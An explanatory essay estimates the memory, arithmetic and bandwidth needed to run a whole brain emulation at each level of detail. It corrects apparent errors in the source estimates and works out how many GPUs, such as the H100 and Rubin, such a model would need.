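# Memory prices and the projected cost of running a whole brain emulation

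## What a projection of emulation cost has to price

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain by running the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Most discussion of the idea goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what scanning, software and computing power the project would take, and when the computers might become affordable.

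Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output, with x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state and update rule F, simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model will match one exactly for long. They therefore suggest a looser test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

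*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show how emulating a brain differs from matching its outputs. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction also matters for cost, because a model that only has to match outputs can use whatever internal state is cheapest, while an emulation has to carry the brain's own state, which is very large.

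Most of the memory an emulation needs is for its synapses. Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. When a neuron receives enough input, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its outgoing fibre. A synapse is a junction where a spike from one neuron affects another. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which neuroscientists think is a large part of how brains learn and remember. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion. The number of synapses is much less certain, with estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. The most precise figure, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

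The model must keep a record for each synapse, with at least the neuron it leads to and its strength (its synaptic state). Because each neuron has thousands of synapses, these records take up most of the memory unless a neuron's own record is a thousand or more times longer. Synapses also account for most of the computation, since each spike arrives at thousands of them and each arrival requires a calculation. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the computing load grows with the number of synapses or, in finer models, with the number of compartments, the short segments into which modellers divide each neuron.

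The cost of an emulation depends most on how detailed the model has to be, which is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changeable synapses. Level 5 adds electrophysiology, meaning the voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron's membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, and the higher levels go through proteins to single molecules at level 10 and quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, participants generally chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought that coarser models might be enough, and two suspected that an emulation would need parts of levels 8 or 9, at least at first.

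### What the hardware supplies

A computer running such a model repeatedly fetches the state x, applies the rule f, and writes the new state back. This loop uses three resources, and a buyer has to pay for all of them.

Arithmetic is the familiar part of the cost. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two numbers stored as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine can do each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists a V100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind AI companies use, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for about $1 billion.

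Memory capacity is the number of bytes a machine can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move between memory and processor. An emulation that takes ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity needs a tenth of the arithmetic per second and a tenth of the bandwidth of one that runs in real time, but it needs just as much memory, because the state is the same size at any speed.

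In an AI server, the processor has a few stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it in the same package. HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. Because the memory chips are stacked and sit millimetres from the processor, there is room for thousands of parallel connections, which carry several terabytes per second on a top AI chip. Ordinary DRAM sits further away, on modules that plug into the circuit board. A server can hold far more of it, but it delivers only some hundreds of gigabytes per second. Flash drives are further away still. They use the same kind of storage as phones and laptops, which keeps its contents without power, and a single fast drive delivers around ten gigabytes per second. Each step away from the processor offers more room and slower access, usually at a lower price per byte.

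Zanichelli and colleagues place the state of a running emulation in DRAM or HBM because it changes constantly. A human-scale model would also spread over thousands of processors, so spikes would have to cross the cables between them. That interconnect is another channel with limited bandwidth.

### The usual projection

Most forecasts include only the cost of arithmetic. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts, which estimated when affordable computers would match the brain's computing power. The forecaster estimates the FLOP/s that the brain model requires, extends the historical trend in price-performance (the FLOP/s that a dollar buys), and uses that trend to find either the year in which a fixed budget will be enough or the cost in a given year.

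In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that level 4 emulation requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By their fit, a dollar spent on ordinary computers in 2007 bought about 2.33 million FLOP/s, so $1 million bought 2.33 trillion. The requirement is about 430,000 times higher, or 5.6 powers of ten. On their trend for ordinary computers, price-performance rises tenfold every 6.4 years, so the gap closes in a little under 36 years. Their table gives 2042 as the year when $1 million buys enough computing power.

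They also give a date of 2019, based on supercomputers, which were improving tenfold every 3.7 years. The column is for a $1 million machine, but its dates can be reproduced only by starting from Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, which cost about $100 million. Their own formula for supercomputer price-performance gives roughly 2026 for $1 million. So a single estimate of the brain's requirement yields dates from 2019 to 2042, depending on which machines the forecaster prices and which starting point they use.

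Recent work still relies on hardware trends. Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* combines trends in supercomputing with trends in brain mapping and recording to project a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later than that. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a partly similar method for AI systems with mind-like traits rather than emulations. Shiller projects the total computing capacity of AI chips, assumes a share for such systems, converts that share into a number of minds, and concludes that computing resources are unlikely to be the main limit on how many there will be.

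The estimates used in the first step often come with a condition that is easy to forget by the third. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. At the V100's price, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $100,000. That figure is for matching what a brain can do by any method, which is less demanding than emulating one. Carlsmith also explicitly idealises by assuming sufficient memory and bandwidth. He calls the focus on FLOP/s a key limitation, adds that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling, and warns against inferring from the estimates which actual computers could do the job.

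Sandberg and Bostrom also ran the same three steps for memory, whose capacity per dollar was then growing tenfold every 4.8 years, and found that $1 million would buy enough for a level 4 emulation by 2019. Processing power for real-time running seemed to them the more serious problem. If their trends had continued, a forecaster could have left memory out with little loss of accuracy. They also noted that a tenfold error in the requirements hardly matters, because it moves the date by only about five years. That holds only while prices keep falling at the old pace, and DRAM prices have fallen far more slowly since about 2010 and rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. If prices stay flat, a tenfold error in the memory requirement changes the cost of the memory tenfold, and waiting does not make up the difference.

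### When memory is the binding constraint

The binding constraint on a job is the resource that runs out first, so adding more of anything else does not help. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and supplies 100 trillion FLOP/s and 100 gigabytes of memory, and a job needs 200 trillion FLOP/s and 2 terabytes. Two machines would cover the arithmetic, but holding the data takes twenty. The buyer pays $200,000 and leaves nine-tenths of the arithmetic capacity idle, while a forecast based on FLOP/s alone would put the cost at $20,000.

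If the maker doubles the arithmetic speed of each machine but keeps its price and memory the same, the forecast drops to $10,000. The buyer still needs twenty machines and pays $200,000, so the forecast has gone from a tenth of the actual cost to a twentieth. For a job that needed 2,000 trillion FLOP/s but only 200 gigabytes, arithmetic would be the limit and the same forecast would be right.

Bandwidth can bind in the same way. If each machine moves 1 terabyte per second and the job has to read its 2 terabytes a hundred times a second, it takes two hundred machines. In general, a job that needs F of arithmetic, M of memory and B of bandwidth, on machines that each supply F₁, M₁ and B₁, takes

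N = max(F/F₁, M/M₁, B/B₁)

machines, and a FLOP-only forecast amounts to assuming that F/F₁ is always the largest of the three. Real buyers have a little more freedom than this, since they can often add DRAM to a machine without buying another processor. Then the bill is a sum of separate purchases, and the dearest of them dominates it.

The invented upgrade, which adds arithmetic but no memory, exaggerates what has happened to real computers. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, with 41 trillion FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory, with the supercomputer El Capitan, which has 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5,400 terabytes. Arithmetic grew about 42,000-fold and memory 540-fold, so El Capitan has about an eightieth as much memory per unit of arithmetic. Bandwidth has also lagged, growing every two years by a factor of 1.6 for memory and 1.4 for the links between chips,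 while peak arithmetic has roughly tripled. Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic and memory the memory wall.

### Running an emulation and scanning a brain

All of this concerns the cost of running an emulation. Making one is a separate expense, which includes preserving a brain, slicing it, imaging it finely enough to see individual synapses and tracing the wiring. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons extrapolates from mouse projects to about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram and tens of billions for each later one. Schons estimates that running a human-scale model with the simplest neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at a few tens of thousands each. On these estimates, the scan is by far the larger expense for a first emulation. But each brain has to be scanned only once, while every copy running at the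 same time needs its own working state, so the hardware matters more as the number of copies grows.

Fitting the model's parameters to recordings of real neurons is a third expense, between scanning the brain and running the emulation. It can take a great deal of computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues chose not to estimate it because it varies so much with the model and the data.

Because of these other steps, a date from a hardware trend marks only the earliest year in which someone with a given budget could buy the machine, not the year an emulation will exist. Neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* gave a median date of 2125 for the first human emulation, decades after most of the hardware dates, and a median 10% chance by 2075.

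The remaining question is how much a FLOP-only projection understates the hardware cost of running one human brain in real time, at a given level of detail and in a given year. The understatement is the ratio of the cost with memory and bandwidth included to the FLOP-only cost. This ratio stays close to one wherever arithmetic is the limiting requirement, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same at every level of detail. In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the required arithmetic rises ten-thousandfold between levels 4 and 5, while the required memory rises by only a quarter. A FLOP-only forecast that is badly wrong for a network of simple spiking neurons could therefore be nearly right for a model one level finer.

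## Counting the bytes an emulation needs at each level of detail

Memory capacity is the easiest of the three resources to estimate, because the answer does not depend on how fast the emulation runs. A modeller lists the kinds of element in the model, multiplies the number of each kind by the bytes that one of them takes up, and adds the results:

M = n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + …

The fruit fly makes a small example. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, give an adult fly about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and each neuron 100, the synapses need 800 megabytes and the neurons 14. A phone has room for that. The human brain has at least a few million times as many synapses, so the same record would take up a few petabytes. (A petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 terabytes, or 10¹⁵ bytes.)

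The memory estimate for a human brain multiplies the number of synapses by the bytes needed per synapse, and both numbers are uncertain. Estimates of the synapse count differ by up to a factor of ten, and the bytes per synapse depend on which synaptic properties the modeller thinks an emulation has to reproduce.

### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom did this multiplication for nine of their eleven levels. Their totals from level 3 up are as follows.

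| Level | What the model tracks | Elements | Bytes each | Total (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 5 | 50 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses | 8 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10 variables | 1 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Metabolites | 10¹⁶ compartments × 100 metabolites | 1 | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Proteins | 10¹⁶ compartments × 1,000 proteins and metabolites | 1 | 10⁷ |
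| 8 | States of protein complexes | as level 7, × 10 states | 1 | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Where the complexes are | as level 7, × 100 states or locations | 1 | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 31 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

At level 4, four of each synapse's eight bytes hold the address of the neuron it leads to. Each of the other four holds one state variable, such as the synapse's strength, as one of 256 values.

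A four-byte address can distinguish about 4.3 billion neurons, which is too few for the whole brain. Identifying one neuron among 86 or 100 billion takes 37 bits, or a little under five bytes. Four bytes are still enough if each processor stores the synapses that arrive at its own neurons, because the address then only has to identify a neuron on that processor. With 20,000 processors, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons, and an address would need only 23 bits.

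At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom count compartments instead of synapses, assuming 10,000 compartments per neuron and ten one-byte variables per compartment. This seems to leave out the wiring. A model with realistic membranes still has to store where each of its 10¹⁵ synapses leads, which adds 4,000 TB at four bytes per address, unless some of the ten variables already hold the addresses.

One byte per variable is also optimistic for a membrane voltage. A neuron's voltage ranges over roughly 150 millivolts, so the 256 values a byte can hold would be about 0.6 millivolts apart. A simulation with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds often changes the voltage by 0.1 millivolts or less per step, which a one-byte variable would round to zero. Simulators usually store such variables in four bytes, which raises the level 5 total to 40,000 TB.

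The memory required rises a hundredfold from level 5 to level 6 because Sandberg and Bostrom make the compartments ten times finer and track a hundred metabolites in each, instead of ten variables. Levels 7 to 9 keep the finer compartments but store more data in each. Level 10 drops compartments and lists every molecule separately, with two bytes for its type, 14 for its position, 14 for its velocity and one for its state. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that all the world's digital storage in 2025 came to about 16 zettabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ TB. Level 9 would fill about a sixteenth of that, while level 10 would need almost 20,000 times the world total.

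Sandberg and Bostrom call all of these order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The estimates for levels 4 and 5 use counts of things that anatomists can see and modellers already simulate, but from level 6 up, the number of compartments and the number of substances worth tracking are both guesses.

They also list the electron-microscope images of a whole brain, at 10⁹ TB after compression. This happens to equal the level 9 total, but the images are raw material for building the emulation. Software reduces them to a list of neurons and synapses that is several hundred thousand times smaller. The images can then stay on disk or tape, so they don't require fast memory.

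### An error of eleven powers of ten

Anyone who looks up the memory requirement of an emulation is likely to find a far larger figure, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. It comes from an appendix in which Sandberg and Bostrom collect earlier estimates of the brain's capacity and add their own. Their estimate assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. Each compartment has four changing variables and ten fixed parameters, at one byte each.

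The assumptions give a much smaller number:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ compartments × 14 bytes × 8 bits = 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits

That is 14,000 TB, close to the 10,000 TB in their level 5 estimate. The printed figure has the right leading digits but an exponent that is too high by eleven, so they probably multiplied by the 10¹¹ neurons twice. The operation count in the same row, 1.2 × 10¹⁸, includes that factor only once. The printed figure, equal to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ TB, is also implausible because it would mean that a model of ion channels needs more than four times as much memory as a list of every molecule in the brain.

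Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the number when they cite the 2008 storage estimates, 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, to show how uncertain the hardware requirements are. With the upper end corrected, the range is about 0.6 to 14 PB, a factor of 22 rather than the more than twelve powers of ten they report.

The lower end also looks wrong, though by much less. It matches a 1995 estimate by Leitl in the same appendix. Leitl assumes 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Each synapse has a 34-bit address and 8 bits each for state, strength and delay, which makes 58 bits. The total is about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits, roughly a tenth of the 5 × 10¹⁵ in the appendix.

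The memory requirement is uncertain by many powers of ten because nobody knows which level of detail is enough. It rises from 50 TB at level 3 to a billion TB at level 9. Even across levels 4 to 6, the range that participants in the 2007 workshop generally chose, it rises from 8,000 TB to a million TB, with almost all of the increase at level 6.

### A lower count of synapses

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the range that neuroscientists now give. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, uses 170 trillion, about a sixth as many. At eight bytes per synapse, the lower count alone reduces the level 4 total from 8 PB to 1.4 PB.

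The lower count is plausible. The neocortex has about 164 trillion synapses, and a human-scale model of the cerebellum that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 5.4 trillion, for a total of about 169 trillion. The cerebellum adds so few because most of its 69 billion neurons are tiny cells with few inputs. The cortex's 16 billion neurons average about 10,000 synapses each, compared with about 2,000 across the whole brain. However, the neocortex figure could be off by 28 trillion in either direction, and the lower count leaves almost nothing for the rest of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say the number of synapses per neuron in different areas of the human brain is surprisingly poorly understood. The true total could be 200 trillion or more, and 10¹⁵ is still possible.

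The memo allows about 100 bits for each synapse, to cover its target, strength, type and position on the receiving neuron. The target's address takes 37 of those bits if it has to identify any neuron in the brain. All the synapses together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly 2 PB. Another 1,000 bits per neuron, for properties such as its firing threshold, add only about 11 TB.

A scan would have to extract this 2 PB of information from the brain. It describes the brain at one moment, and a running emulation also needs memory for the variables that change as spikes arrive.

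### The two scenarios of the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the memory of a running emulation for two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each with a single variable, its voltage, which adds up incoming signals and drifts back towards rest. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. At a synapse, each spike produces a current that rises and then dies away.

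The other model uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. Each synapse has a stock of transmitter that spikes use up and that refills over time, so the effect of a spike depends on how recently others arrived. Zanichelli and colleagues call this scenario moderately complex and stress that it is not an upper bound, since highly detailed neurons might need hundreds of compartments.

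Both scenarios use 32-bit (four-byte) variables. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a total of about 1 to 3 PB for a human brain and 1 to 2 TB for a mouse brain, but don't specify which part of each range belongs to which model. Dividing the human total by 170 trillion synapses gives 6 to 18 bytes per synapse. The mouse total gives roughly 4 to 10 bytes per synapse, based on about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a brain volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. Either the totals are loosely rounded or the underlying synapse counts differ.

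In an appendix, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes 16 bytes per synapse for the more complex model, or 2.7 PB in total. The author prepared these estimates with the help of the AI model Claude and calls them rough. Sixteen bytes can hold a four-byte address and, at four bytes each, the three variables of a Tsodyks-Markram synapse (the transmitter left, the share that each spike releases, and the current that flows), but this leaves no room for the synapse's strength. A simulator can make room by storing one total current per neuron instead of a separate current per synapse, as long as the currents all fade at the same rate.

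If the simpler model adds up the currents in the same way, it needs only an address and a strength for each synapse, which take eight bytes, or 1.4 PB in total. Counts of 8 and 16 bytes per synapse cover most of the published range of 1 to 3 PB, although this is a reconstruction and Zanichelli and colleagues may have counted differently. They define storage as the memory for changing state variables. If they left out addresses and fixed strengths, those would add another 1.4 PB to each scenario.

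Modeling neurons more realistically adds little to these totals. A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment has four variables, its voltage and three that describe how open the ion channels are. At 4 bytes per variable, a neuron with five compartments takes 80 bytes, and 86 billion neurons take about 7 TB, or 0.25% of the 2.7 PB. Almost all of the difference between the two scenarios comes from the synapses.

An average neuron's 2,000 synapses take about 32,000 bytes at 16 bytes each. A compartment with ten four-byte variables takes 40 bytes, so a neuron's compartments use as much memory as its synapses when there are about 800 of them. At Sandberg and Bostrom's 10,000 compartments per neuron, the compartments need about twelve times as much memory as the synapses.

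### Which bytes change, and how often

The simulator has to rewrite some bytes in a synapse's record more often than others. The table adds up the record for 170 trillion synapses, using four-byte values. The 16 bytes for long-term plasticity come from the same memo, which doubles the record to allow for them.

| Part of the record | Bytes | Running total | When it changes in a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
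| Address | 4 | 0.7 PB | Over days to weeks, as synapses form and disappear |
| Strength | 4 | 1.4 PB | Over minutes to hours, with learning |
| Short-term variables | 8 | 2.7 PB | Over fractions of a second to seconds |
| Long-term plasticity variables | 16 | 5.4 PB | From milliseconds to hours |

Both of the 2025 scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synaptic strength that come with learning. Each synapse's address and strength then stay fixed, so the simulator only reads them, and two copies of the same person on one machine could share them. But such an emulation cannot form new memories, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that it would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. That might be enough for a test, but not for a good emulation of a person.

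Learning rules need extra variables at each synapse. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if its spikes tend to arrive just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if they arrive just after, so the simulator has to store how recently the neuron on each side fired. Other rules track the calcium that enters the synapse, or whether a recent change has become permanent. The memo raises the allowance from 16 to 32 bytes per synapse to cover all of these variables, which brings the total to a little over 5 PB.

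That doubling is the least certain number in the count. Modellers' learning rules were fitted to laboratory stimulation, and nobody knows whether they hold for a brain's natural activity over days. Drugs, hormones, sleep and small genetic differences affect learning through molecules that these rules do not include. If an emulation had to track a hundred concentrations at every synapse, in four bytes each, it would need another 68 PB. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 6, which tracks a hundred metabolites in each of 10¹⁶ compartments, needs 1,000 PB.

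An emulation should need around 5 PB if the simple rules are nearly right, and ten to several hundred times more if learning cannot be reproduced without modeling its chemistry. Finding out which is true will take experiments on how synapses change, not better hardware.

### How much information a synapse's strength holds

The figures so far are counts of what a simulator stores. Neuroscientists have also tried to measure how much information a synapse holds, and their results are much smaller.

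*Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) examined pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of a neuron. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes, so any difference in their size shows how precisely the brain sets it. The paired synapses were very similar in size. At that precision, the whole range of synapse sizes contains about 26 distinguishable values, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat et al., 2024) used a different statistical method and found 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

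Both measurements use size as a stand-in for strength. In support of this, Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Holler and colleagues in which size reliably predicted strength in the mouse cortex. The results are on the high side of the older estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom list. Those estimates were slightly under one bit per synapse from models of memory networks, a quarter of a bit from a model fitted to Purkinje cells (the large output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex), and three to five bits from arguments based on geometry.

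Storing the strengths of 170 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would take about 100 TB. An emulation that can learn needs about fifty times as much, mostly because the strength is a small part of the record for each synapse. The address takes another 37 bits, which brings the total to 42 bits per synapse, or 0.9 PB, before adding any variables that change from moment to moment.

A simulator also needs finer steps than the brain's final precision suggests, because a single learning event may change a synapse's strength by much less than one twenty-sixth of its range. If the simulator could store only 26 values, it would round away each such change and the synapse would never learn. Modellers therefore usually store strengths in 16 or 32 bits, although fewer can be enough with the right methods.

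Estimates of what people remember are smaller still. Landauer's 1986 estimate, also on Sandberg and Bostrom's list, assumes that people learn about two bits per second while awake. Over a lifetime this comes to 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, or less than 200 megabytes. An emulation would need more storage than this because it has to store the brain itself, though the figure may be a fair estimate of what someone could show they had learned.

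### Low, middle and high counts

For level 4, the low count is about 1.4 PB, based on 170 trillion synapses at eight bytes each, with fixed strengths and no short-term changes. The middle count is about 5.4 PB. It uses 32 bytes per synapse because level 4, as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, includes synapses that change. The high count is 32 PB, based on 32 bytes for each of their 10¹⁵ synapses. Their original estimate of 8 PB is between the middle and high counts.

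For level 5, the low count is the 2025 report's five-compartment scenario at 16 bytes per synapse. The middle count is 5.4 PB for synapses that can learn plus 1.7 PB for 500 compartments per neuron, each with ten four-byte variables. Five hundred is an arbitrary choice from the "hundreds" that detailed models might need. The high count is 40 PB for 10¹⁵ compartments plus 32 PB for 10¹⁵ synapses. It is generous because it assumes 10,000 compartments even for the tiny cells of the cerebellum.

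Above level 5 there is only the 2008 estimate at each level, which is good to a power of ten at best.

| Level of detail | Low (PB) | Middle (PB) | High (PB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 1.4 | 5.4 | 32 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2.7 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 6, metabolites | no estimate | 1,000 | no estimate |
| 7, proteins | no estimate | 10,000 | no estimate |
| 8, states of protein complexes | no estimate | 100,000 | no estimate |
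| 9, locations of complexes | no estimate | 1,000,000 | no estimate |
| 10, single molecules | no estimate | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | no estimate |

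## Testing whether arithmetic, memory capacity or bandwidth sets the bill

Dividing the emulation's arithmetic, memory and bandwidth requirements by what one processor supplies gives three processor counts, and the largest sets the hardware bill. For example, the H100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, has 80 GB of HBM, reads it at about 3.35 terabytes per second, and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cluster of 100,000 H100s at the AI company xAI, with a theoretical speed of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

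Comparing a machine's ratio of bytes to FLOP/s with the emulation's shows whether memory or arithmetic runs out first. The H100 has 80 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 0.00008 bytes per FLOP/s. The emulation's ratio is the bytes it needs divided by the FLOP/s it needs. If the emulation's ratio is higher, memory runs out first, and dividing it by the machine's ratio gives the factor by which a forecast based only on FLOP/s underestimates the number of processors. If it is lower, arithmetic runs out first and the forecast is right, unless bandwidth is the tighter limit.

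### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate arithmetic by multiplying the number of elements by the FLOP per element per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 4, each synapse requires 10 FLOP per step, and the model runs 1,000 steps per second. From level 5 up, each element requires 1,000 FLOP per step, with at least 10,000 steps per second. The table combines their totals with their byte counts.

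| Level | FLOP/s needed | Bytes per FLOP/s | H100s for memory | H100s for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 625 | 1 |
| 4 | 10¹⁸ | 0.008 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10²² | 10⁻⁶ | 125,000 | 10 million |
| 6 | 10²⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 12.5 million | 10 billion |
| 7 | 10²⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 125 million | 100 billion |
| 8 | 10²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 billion | 1 trillion |
| 9 | 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 12.5 billion | 10¹⁵ |
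| 10 | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10²⁸ |

The H100's ratio of 0.00008 falls between the ratios for levels 4 and 5. Level 4 needs 1,000 GPUs for arithmetic but 100,000 for memory. At level 5, arithmetic takes 80 times as many GPUs as memory does.

More detail makes the emulation compute-bound because the processor does far more work on each stored byte. A synapse at level 4 is stored in eight bytes and needs 10 FLOP a thousand times a second, or 1,250 FLOP/s per byte. A compartment at level 5 is stored in ten bytes and needs 1,000 FLOP ten thousand times a second, or a million FLOP/s per byte.

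The synapse count hardly affects the ratio of memory to arithmetic at level 4. Nearly all of both scale with the number of synapses, so using 170 trillion instead of 10¹⁵ cuts them by about the same factor. Storing 32 bytes per synapse, which allows for learning, however, makes level 4 four times as memory-bound as in the table.

Two of the arithmetic figures are wrong. At level 4, 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the printed total. The products in all the other rows are correct. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, arithmetic requires 10,000 H100s and memory still requires 100,000, so level 4 remains memory-bound.

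At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom label the 1,000 FLOP as the arithmetic for one millisecond, but multiply it by 10,000 steps per second as if it covered only a tenth of a millisecond. The figure seems to come from Izhikevich's comparison of neuron models, which they reproduce and in which a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. At that rate, each compartment needs 1.2 million FLOP/s and 10¹⁵ compartments need 1.2 × 10²¹, about an eighth of the printed total. Level 5 then takes 1.2 million H100s for arithmetic and 125,000 for memory, so it is still compute-bound, but by a factor of ten instead of eighty.

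The appendix row that overstates memory by a factor of 10¹¹ also understates arithmetic. The row lists 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but that is the number of operations needed to simulate one millisecond. A forecaster who used that figure would conclude that level 5 needs only 1,200 H100s for arithmetic and would wrongly call it memory-bound.

### A current processor, and which FLOP/s to count

For the Rubin GPU, which reached the market in 2026, NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM, a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second and 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That is 0.00007 bytes of memory per FLOP/s, almost the same as the H100. Level 4 needs about 28,000 Rubins to hold its memory and 250 to reach the printed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

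NVIDIA also gives totals for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs, which would have 12 PB of HBM and 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. By Sandberg and Bostrom's byte counts, either a level 4 or a level 5 emulation would fit in that memory. A level 5 emulation needs 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to run in real time, by the corrected figure, so it would run at about a seventh of that speed.

A Rubin reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only when it multiplies large matrices, which is most of the work in AI. For other arithmetic it reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, about a thirtieth as many, and 3.3 × 10¹³ on 64-bit numbers. Brain simulators mostly do this other arithmetic, because they look up scattered synapses and update each neuron's equations separately. Zanichelli and colleagues count arithmetic in 16-bit operations but store state in 32-bit variables, so their estimate of the arithmetic cost is lower than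 it would be if the simulator calculated at the precision it stores.

The choice changes the number of Rubins by a factor of 30 or more:

| Arithmetic rate | Level 4, as printed (10¹⁸) | Level 4, multiplied out (10¹⁹) | Level 5, corrected (1.2 × 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, matrices only | 250 | 2,500 | 300,000 |
| 32-bit, general | 7,700 | 77,000 | 9.2 million |
| 64-bit, general | 30,000 | 300,000 | 36 million |
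| *For comparison, memory* | *28,000* | *28,000* | *35,000* |

At the general 32-bit rate, level 4 is memory-bound on the printed figure and compute-bound on the corrected one. So part of the hundredfold gap at the H100's peak rate came from counting FLOP/s that a simulator can't use. Level 5 is compute-bound in every row, but a FLOP-only forecast can still underestimate the number of GPUs required by a factor of thirty if it divides by the advertised 16-bit rate and the simulator needs 32-bit arithmetic.

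### Reading every synapse at every step

The 10¹⁹ FLOP/s estimate assumes that the simulator recalculates, and therefore reads, every synapse a thousand times a second. Reading 8 PB every millisecond takes 8 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second of memory bandwidth. That would require about 417,000 Rubins, 15 times as many as it takes to hold the data, or 2.4 million H100s.

These numbers follow from how long a GPU takes to read all of its memory, which is 15 milliseconds for a Rubin and 24 for an H100. To read the data in one millisecond, the buyer has to spread them over 15 times as many Rubins, or 24 times as many H100s, as it takes to store them, and leave most of each GPU's memory empty.

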